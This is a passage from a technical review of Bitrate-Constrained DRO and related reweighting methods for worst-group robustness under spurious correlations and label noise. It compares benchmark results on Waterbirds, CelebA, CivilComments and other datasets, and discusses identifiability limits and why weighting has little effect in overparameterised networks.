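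JTT mainly upweighted the mislabelled points, and its learner memorised them using the noise features. The learner also memorised the minority points and continued to rely on the spurious feature. BR-DRO upweighted only minority points, and its learner came to rely on the core feature.

The paper argues that no function of a few features can separate the mislabelled points from the rest. Here too, the recorded label complicates the argument, because a core feature that contradicts it is a sign of a wrong label, just as a spurious feature that contradicts it is a sign of a minority point. If minority points and wrong labels are equally common, half of the points whose spurious feature contradicts the recorded label are mislabelled. The core feature is probably a weak sign of a wrong label, since learners tend to prefer the spurious feature when it is less noisy than the core feature. The outcome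 may therefore depend on how noisy each feature is, and we cannot tell from one constructed dataset how often it would occur.

### Intersecting groups in CivilComments

The usual evaluation on CivilComments has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* adds a group for each combination of a pair of identities and a label, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. The 28 pairs add 56 groups, for a total of 72. No method trained on the new groups, and Group DRO still used the original 16.

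| Method | Worst of 16 groups | Worst of 72 groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.2 | 52.8 |
| CVaR | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Class balancing | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 68.7 | 62.9 |
| BR-DRO, linear | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 63.0 |

Every score falls, partly because adding groups can only lower a minimum. JTT falls the most, by almost 9 points, and BR-DRO now matches Group DRO. This supports one argument for BR-DRO, that an adversary working from features may also protect intersections of groups, whereas labels protect only the groups someone thought to define. But class balancing is again only 0.6 to 1.0 points behind BR-DRO, with standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9, so most of this protection may come from correcting the shortage of toxic comments, which make up 11% of the training set.

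### A later rerun

In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023), Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues reran BR-DRO as a baseline for their own method. The colleagues included Amrith Setlur, the first author of the original BR-DRO paper. They replaced the ResNet-50 with a pretrained vision transformer for Waterbirds and added MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They tuned all methods using group labels.

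| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.4 | 67.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.9 | 67.5 |
| BR-DRO | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO | 93.9 | 78.0 |

On Waterbirds, BR-DRO beat ERM by 1.3 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation of either method over five runs. ERM with a penalty on the size of the network's final activations scored 86.4%. BR-DRO's CivilComments score of 68.9% is probably not a new measurement, because both the score and its reported error of 0.7 are identical to the 2023 figures for the linear version.

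Kulkarni and colleagues argue that pretraining has shrunk the advantage of robust methods. When they trained the Waterbirds network from scratch, JTT scored 49.9% on the worst group and ERM scored 10.1%. With pretraining, the difference was half a percentage point. They did not train BR-DRO from scratch, so its advantage in that setting is unknown.

MultiNLI is a useful test of the adversary because its three classes are equally large, so class balancing has almost nothing to correct. The task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The misleading feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, since 76% of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions. The rare groups are the other pairs with a negation word, and they should be simple by any reasonable standard. Group DRO gains 10.4 points over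 ERM, while BR-DRO gains 0.9.

MultiNLI may not measure reliance on a misleading feature. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared a network trained by ERM with one trained with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. The reweighted network gave the worst group's correct labels a higher likelihood than the ERM network did on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but not on MultiNLI, which suggests that the shortcut is not the main difficulty there. Even so, Group DRO's gain shows that some reweighting of these groups helps, and BR-DRO's adversary did not find it.

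Bell and colleagues also found that a method's rank on one benchmark often does not predict its rank on another. In earlier results for 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. BR-DRO's results on three datasets are therefore limited evidence of how well it would perform on a new one.

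### Clean-benchmark scores as of 2026

Newer methods have surpassed BR-DRO's 2023 scores. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists results for methods that have group labels only on the validation set. These methods use the labels differently, so the next table includes how each one uses them, along with BR-DRO's 2023 scores.

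| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| BR-DRO (2023) | tuning | 86.3–86.4 | 80.4–80.9 | 68.7–68.9 |
| AFR | tuning | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 |
| LEIA | tuning | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 |
| SSA | inferring training groups | 89.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| GIC | inferring training groups | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 |
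| POTER | computing the weights | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 |

AFR and LEIA are the fairest comparison for BR-DRO because they also use the group labels only for tuning. Both score about 4 points higher than BR-DRO on Waterbirds. On the other two datasets, LEIA is also about 4 points ahead, while AFR is close to BR-DRO. An easier test setup is unlikely to explain the difference on Waterbirds, since JTT's score there is 2.8 points lower than in the 2023 benchmark. But scores vary between runs of the same method. When Jo and colleagues ran AFR themselves on the clean datasets, it reached 88.3% on Waterbirds and 80.9% on CelebA.

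AFR and LEIA both start from an ERM network and upweight examples that it predicts poorly. They don't restrict which examples can gain weight, but they limit how much of the network the reweighting can change. AFR retrains only the last layer. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes LEIA under its current name, MARLA. MARLA finds the few directions in feature space along which the poorly predicted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the network's output using only those directions. On clean benchmarks, limiting the learner seems to work at least as well as limiting the adversary, but the comparison is indirect because neither of these 2026 papers includes BR-DRO among its baselines.

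POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, relies more on the group labels. It builds a reference set from validation examples, mostly from the rare groups, and gives each training example a score that rises with its distance from reference examples of the same class. The weights are proportional to exp(−score/τ), where τ is a hyperparameter. These weights solve a KL-penalised problem like the one behind the KL ball, but with closeness to the reference set in place of the loss. On Waterbirds, POTER raises the two rare groups' share of the total weight from 5% to about 36%.

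*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the validation labels, using them to fit the network's final layer. It reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% across its benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that uses the same labels.

This use of validation labels was already effective when BR-DRO appeared. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) trained a classifier on the validation set to predict the misleading attribute, then ran a version of Group DRO in which each training example belongs to several groups with different probabilities. This method scored 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. With group labels on just 988 CelebA validation images, it still reached 89.4%, over 8 points more than BR-DRO. So anyone with the labels needed to tune BR-DRO as in the 2023 benchmark would probably get better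 results by also training on them.

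## When the limit fails

An information budget protects the learner only if the groups that matter are easier to describe than the wrong labels. The standard benchmarks nearly meet this condition, because one visible feature defines each rare group and most of the labels are right. Other data may not meet it, because wrong labels can have a short description too. Reweighting the training set also can't produce some distribution shifts. Even when the condition holds, someone has to choose the budget, and a large network can make the weights irrelevant by fitting every example.

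### Wrong labels with a short description

The counting argument for the budget relies on the assumption that no feature marks the mislabelled examples. But a feature that contradicts the recorded label can be a sign of a wrong label, and BR-DRO's adversary receives both as input. Among images labelled "waterbird", the adversary could select those with a land background or those in which the bird looks like a landbird. If both properties are among 1,000 equally likely features, each takes 10 bits to specify, and no budget allows the first while excluding the second. Training may even make the second easier to select, because it pushes the two kinds of bird apart in feature space, and a wide margin lets the adversary select a group with a smaller penalty on the squared norm.

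An adversary can concentrate weight on wrong labels even when the features are imperfect. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the features indicate the true class 95% of the time. The examples whose labels contradict the features then include 9.5% of the data with wrong labels and 4.5% with right ones. An adversary that puts all its weight on these examples raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 68%.

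This bears on the synthetic task in which BR-DRO upweighted only minority points. If the core feature there has a standard deviation of 1, its sign is right 84% of the time, and at 10% label noise, 37% of the points where it contradicts the recorded label are mislabelled. With a standard deviation of 10, that share is under 12%, barely above the 10% in the whole dataset. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* does not report the standard deviation, so the adversary may have failed to upweight mislabelled points because the core feature was too noisy to identify them. A pretrained network recognises birds much more reliably than such a noisy feature predicts the label.

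### Waterbirds with flipped labels

An adversary that uses only the label and the background can also put most of its weight on mislabelled examples, because label noise moves some landbirds on land into the observed group "waterbird on land". There are 62 landbirds on land for every waterbird on land, so at a noise rate of 1.6%, half of that observed group would be mislabelled.

| Labels flipped | "Waterbird on land": real | Mislabelled | "Landbird on water": real | Mislabelled |
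|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 350 (87%) | 166 | 106 (39%) |
| 20% | 45 | 700 (94%) | 147 | 211 (59%) |
| 30% | 39 | 1,049 (96%) | 129 | 317 (71%) |

In the other two observed groups, at most 7% of the labels are wrong. The noise is random, but most of it is in two groups that are simple by any standard.

Jo and colleagues flipped training labels at these rates and compared POTER with several methods, including two that target label noise. KNN-RAD corrects each label using the image's nearest neighbours in feature space, then retrains the last layer. END oversamples images that seem, from the network's uncertainty, to lack the misleading feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The JTT and END figures come from END's paper.

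| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, no added noise | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 58.8 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

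Group DRO is the most informative case for an information budget because it lost 38 points on Waterbirds even though its adversary uses few bits. The adversary chooses among four groups, so under a uniform prior it never uses more than 2 bits, while picking one of 1,000 features takes about 10.

The group counts suggest why. This assumes that the groups follow the recorded labels, and that the learner recognises the bird and the background but cannot tell which labels are wrong. At 30% noise, the observed groups "waterbird on land" and "landbird on land" both consist almost entirely of landbirds on land, with opposite labels. To minimise the larger of the two groups' losses, the learner has to give such a bird a 49% probability of being a waterbird, whereas ERM would give it about 30%. A learner this uncertain will get many of these birds wrong, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 52.2%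 is about what guessing would achieve.

Jo and colleagues do not say whether they assigned examples to Group DRO's groups using the flipped labels or the true ones. If they used the true labels, about 30% of each group would be mislabelled, and changing the group shares could not raise that proportion. The collapse would then more likely come from the network memorising wrong labels.

The best evidence for BR-DRO is the noise experiment in its own paper, where it beat JTT, CVaR and ERM, perhaps because its penalty keeps the weights close together. But that experiment did not include Group DRO, and Jo and colleagues did not run BR-DRO, so these papers contain no comparison of the two under noise.

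Tuning on clean validation labels is another defence. On CivilComments, 30% noise reduced Group DRO from 69.0% to 50.1%, but AFR only from 66.2% to 63.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute AFR's smaller drop to tuning its reweighting strength on clean validation data, which under noise favoured nearly equal weights within each class. A BR-DRO user could likewise raise the penalty until the adversary does little harm, but this would also remove most of the adversary's benefit.

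POTER avoids the problem by comparing each training image with a clean reference set instead of using the loss. On Waterbirds without added training noise, it still reached 89.8% with about 60 reference images instead of 599. Flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered its score to 82.5%, even though about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were then landbirds. Weighting images by their plain distance to the nearest reference images gave only 76.7%, so how the reference set is used also matters.

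### Noise concentrated in the rare groups

KNN-RAD relies on the features revealing the true class, the same fact that could help an adversary find wrong labels. This stops working when the errors cluster. In another experiment, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the rare groups. On Waterbirds, flipping 60% of these labels changes about 144 of them, or 3% of the training set. KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy there fell from 88.1% with 10% of the rare groups' labels wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong. On CelebA it fell from 79.4% to 63.7%. Once most of a rare group is mislabelled, a correctly labelled image has mostly mislabelled neighbours, and KNN-RAD changes its label to match theirs. At the highest noise rate, POTER still scored 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA.

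This kind of noise could be less harmful to an adversary that uses only label and background, because no landbirds on land enter the observed group "waterbird on land". That group shrinks to 22 images but contains no wrong labels. An adversary that also uses the bird's appearance could single out the 144 mislabeled images directly. The experiment covered only KNN-RAD and POTER, so both predictions are untested.

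Real labelling errors can also follow a simple feature. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that Waterbirds labels three landbird species as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Part of this gain may come from the corrected test labels, since a correct answer on a mislabelled test image counts as an error. A species can be described fairly briefly, so an information budget that admits useful features could easily admit this error too.

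### Shifts the adversary cannot produce

The bound keeps the adversary from concentrating on arbitrary sets of wrong labels, but it equally keeps it from concentrating on a real group that has no short description. In the 1,000-point example, naming the 50 minority points takes 282 bits if no feature describes them. With a budget of 10 bits, the adversary can then put at most 11/282, or 4%, of its probability on the function that selects exactly those points. This limitation follows from the deliberate choice to assume simple groups, and a designer can reduce it only by adding the right functions to the prior.

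A group can also be simple to describe but missing from the learner's features. The weights BR-DRO's adversary assigns depend only on those features and the label, so any two examples that match on both get the same weight. Suppose 95% of patients come from hospital A and 5% from hospital B, and the features don't indicate the hospital. Certain feature values are equally common at both hospitals, but among patients with those values, 10% at A and 90% at B have the disease. The natural way to help hospital B would be to upweight these patients when they have the disease, but 68% of those who do come from A. No final layer on these features could predict well at both hospitals, so the learner would first need better features. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* does not test such a case.

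Shifts inside a group cause a different problem. Jo and colleagues built three benchmarks in which the rare group changes between training and testing. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CMNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, the rare group's images are rotated 90° at test time.

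Reweighting cannot prepare the learner for blond men with glasses if the training set has none. The paper therefore rejects KL balls within groups and uses a Wasserstein distance, which lets examples move. Its hierarchical method solves

min over θ, max over q, of Σ q(g) E_g[ max over z′ with ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε_g of ℓ(θ; z′, y) ]

Here z(x) is the learner's feature vector, E_g is the average over group g, and the inner adversary may move z(x) by up to ε_g in the most harmful direction. A group with n_g training examples has radius ε_g = ε/√n_g, so the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is 7.9 times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In each round, the algorithm takes one gradient step on the features, updates the group shares with exponential weights as in Group DRO, and then updates the learner.

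| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical method, original | Hierarchical method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 94.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

The original Waterbirds figures use the corrected labels. With the uncorrected labels, Group DRO seemed to do better after the shift than before it. On CelebA, glasses alone lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by almost 30 points, and moving the features recovered 12 of them. The method requires group labels in training. An adversary like BR-DRO's could in principle move features as well, but it would need another way to set the radius, since it has no access to the group sizes.

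### Satellite images and tissue slides

Two of the datasets in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* involve shifts of this kind. FMoW trains on satellite images from before 2013 and tests on later ones, so the world has changed as well as the mix of regions. Camelyon17 tests on tissue slides from hospitals absent from the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, average |
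|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.3 | 32.4 | 70.6 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 52.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| BR-DRO, linear | 53.1 | 32.3 | 71.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 52.1 | 31.8 | 66.3 |
| Class balancing | 50.8 | 30.9 | 69.9 |
| CVaR | 51.5 | 31.0 | 66.8 |
| Group DRO | 51.9 | 30.4 | 68.5 |

BR-DRO roughly matches ERM. Its linear version is 0.6 points ahead of ERM on Camelyon17, but this lead is smaller than either method's standard error (1.0 for BR-DRO and 1.6 for ERM). The clustering methods GEORGE and BPA also fall short of ERM on FMoW's worst region, at 30.6% and 30.7%.

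The paper suggests that BR-DRO does better than the other robust methods because some simple latent groups may underlie the new domains. The results fit equally well with an adversary whose weights stay close to equal, which produces almost the same model as ERM. The researchers tuned these runs on validation data from outside the training distribution, which would favour such an adversary if reweighting did not help. Either way, BR-DRO avoids most of the harm of preparing for the wrong shift, whereas CVaR lost 1.8 points on average in FMoW and 3.8 in Camelyon17.

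### Choosing the budget without group labels

BR-DRO's benchmark scores depend on validation data with group labels. An appendix of *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests the method with fewer group labels. Only a fraction of the minority validation examples had them, and the researchers selected settings by a weighted mean of average and worst-group validation accuracy. The weight on worst-group accuracy equaled the labeled fraction, so at zero they used average accuracy alone. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test set.

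| Dataset | Labelled fraction | CVaR | Just Train Twice | BR-DRO, bottleneck | BR-DRO, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0 | 63.9 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds | 2% | 65.8 | 73.9 | 77.6 | 75.2 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 72.6 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 74.1 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 0 | 33.6 | 42.1 | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| CelebA | 2% | 40.4 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 63.5 |
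| CelebA | 5% | 60.4 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| CelebA | 10% | 63.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 80.4 |

Without group labels, BR-DRO loses about 17 points on Waterbirds and 25 to 28 on CelebA compared with full tuning. It still outperforms competing methods by at least 5 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, so the limit does seem to make the method less sensitive to bad settings. But its Waterbirds scores are then below the 71.0% that ERM reached in the paper's main results, so someone without group labels could have done slightly better on that dataset by not using an adversary.

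The Waterbirds figure may even be optimistic. Each kind of bird in the validation set appears about equally often on land and on water, so the average contains much information about the rare groups unless it is reweighted to the training proportions. A user whose validation data resemble the training data would have less information about those groups.

Encouragingly, a few labels were enough to bring BR-DRO close to its best score on Waterbirds, despite the noise in such a small sample. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so 10% of them is about 13 images, and an accuracy of 85% measured on 13 images has a standard error of about 10 points. Finding such images can take more work than labelling them. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men among 19,867 images, so finding 18 of them by random search would mean checking about 2,000 images.

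The penalty strength needs tuning because both very strong and weak penalties give poor results. With a very strong penalty, the linear version reduces to ERM at half the learning rate, while the bottleneck version can still shift weight between the classes. With a weak penalty, both versions score about the same as CVaR. Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a strength between these extremes, because methods that help the rare groups often lower it.

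When some training examples have group labels, those labels can limit the adversary directly. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) lets the adversary assign the unlabelled examples to groups, as long as the labelled examples keep their groups and each group's total share stays close to a known or estimated proportion. If the true assignment meets these conditions, the objective is an upper bound on the Group DRO objective.

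How much this helps depends on the number of labels. With no labels and exact group proportions, the adversary would fill the smallest group with the highest-loss examples, so the objective would be CVaR with α equal to that group's share. On Waterbirds, with 10% of the images labelled, about 6 of the 56 places in the smallest group would go to real members, and the adversary could fill the other 50 with mislabelled images.

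### What the training data cannot reveal

More data and better tuning would not remove every difficulty, because inputs and labels alone cannot determine which features are misleading. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for data pooled from several environments, meaning sets of data collected under different conditions. An invariant feature keeps the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature does not. The paper shows that for any pooled distribution with spurious features, a different process with different invariant features generates exactly the same distribution.

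Their example has a binary label and two binary features. In the pooled data, feature 1 agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature 2 agrees 85% of the time. Feature 1 could be invariant, with feature 2 agreeing with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or feature 2 could be invariant, with feature 1 agreeing 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. If the two environments are equally large, pooling them gives identical data in both cases.

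Lin and colleagues turned this into two image datasets. The invariant feature is a digit's shape in one and its colour in the other. The spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of test examples. IRM searches for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, and EIIL does the same after inferring the environments from a trained network's errors. LfF upweights examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong.

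| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Every method without environment labels failed on one of the two datasets. BR-DRO would face the same problem, because shape and colour are both simple and a budget that allows one can also allow the other. Hedging by guessing whenever the features disagree does not solve this. In the two-feature example, it would score 42.5% in the first case and 47.5% in the second, whereas using only the invariant feature would score 75% and 85%.

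The theorem also explains why rare groups and wrong labels are hard to tell apart. Suppose someone built Waterbirds as a background classification task and mislabeled exactly the 240 images that now form the two rare groups. The images and labels would be the same as in the actual training set, but a good learner should ignore those 240 images instead of upweighting them. Only outside knowledge about the purpose of the labels can determine whether to ignore or upweight them. In BR-DRO, this knowledge has to come from the prior or from validation labels.

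ZIN uses an additional variable, such as the time or place each example was recorded, as a source of outside knowledge. The adversary divides the data into environments using only this variable, and searches for the division in which separate classifiers would most outperform the shared one. This also limits the adversary to groups that can be described by the variable, so it cannot single out a set of examples that does not depend on time or place. Satellite images already come with such a variable.

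*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) studies the same problem for graph data, such as molecules, and argues that suitable extra information is often unavailable or expensive, and that nobody can verify that it meets the requirements without further assumptions. In one of its examples, the invariant part of a graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the misleading part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both parts disagree with the label 20% of the time. Two methods that try to recover the environments from such data failed and did worse than ERM.

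Environment labels do not always suffice either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that even unlimited data can leave the invariant features undetermined if the misleading features behave the same way in every environment. In a linear model where the environments differ sufficiently, the data needed per environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments and to the square of how much the misleading features vary between them.

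Finding the invariant feature can also be computationally hard. If a certain sparse search problem is hard, there are cases with just two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can. This is a worst-case result that rests on an unproved assumption, so it does not imply that ordinary image datasets are this hard.

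*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) considers a linear model in which an unobserved cause affects both the input and the noise in the output. With a single input of variance 1, the fitted slope is 1.5 both when the true slope is 1 and the covariance between input and noise is 0.5, and when the true slope is 1.5 and the covariance is zero. If the noise is Gaussian with suitable variance, the two cases give the same training data. But if the input later shifts a lot, the best slope is close to 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

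Kostin and colleagues propose minimising the worst risk over all the models that fit the training data, and they prove that existing robust methods can fall short of this optimum. On gene expression data, those methods also fell further behind as the share of test data from unseen environments grew. A KL limit does not minimise this worst risk, because it considers only reweightings of the training data. It cannot account for a second explanation of the data that would matter only under a new kind of shift.

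### Networks that fit every training example

Even the right weights may have little effect. For an example that the network already classifies correctly, the cross-entropy loss is roughly exp(−m), where m is the margin by which the score of the recorded label exceeds that of the alternative. Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives

w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

so a weight of 20 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 20, or 3.0. This matters a great deal when margins are around 3. But a network that can fit all its training data keeps increasing its margins, and at 100 the same weight changes the effective margin by 3%. In the long run the decision boundary hardly depends on the weights.

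*Importance Tempering* (2022) cites several studies that found weighting has little or no effect on test performance in deep networks trained to convergence. It also cites a proof that weights which change during training do not improve on ERM in such networks. The proof is relevant to any adversary, whatever its KL limit. Group DRO had this problem on Waterbirds until a stronger penalty kept the network from fitting every training image (see the first section).

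Sagawa and colleagues found on three datasets that a strong penalty on the parameters greatly reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, but had little effect in models too small to fit all the data. The strong penalty was not needed for low average error. Its benefit stops growing beyond a certain strength, and making a strongly penalised model larger can still increase its worst-group error. Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training before the margins grow large, and it also leaves the model less time to memorise wrong labels.

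Subsampling avoids the problem by removing examples instead of reducing their weights. The network must still eventually fit an example with a weight of 0.01, but not one with a weight of zero. BR-DRO's sigmoid never outputs zero, so its adversary alone cannot remove examples. The BR-DRO experiments therefore used regularisation, early stopping and subsampling. The drawback of subsampling is that it discards data. Balancing the Waterbirds classes this way reduces the 4,795 images to 2,226, and balancing all four groups reduces them to 224.

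Another approach changes the loss. If the loss falls with the margin m as 1/m instead of exp(−m), a weight of 20 has the same effect as dividing m by 20, however large m is. *Importance Tempering* replaces the weights with group temperatures, which rescale the network's scores inside the loss. It reports higher worst-group accuracy even for networks that can fit all their data.

These methods restore the weights' influence, but also its drawbacks. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) compares two ways of setting the adjustments for a majority and a minority group. Equal adjustments gave the lowest majority error, but in the worst case, with a minority of fixed size, the squared signal had to grow in proportion to the number of training examples before the minority error vanished. Adjustments proportional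 to group size removed that requirement but worsened the majority error. The penalty strength, stopping time and adjustments all have to be chosen along with the information budget, and average validation accuracy is a poor guide to any of them.
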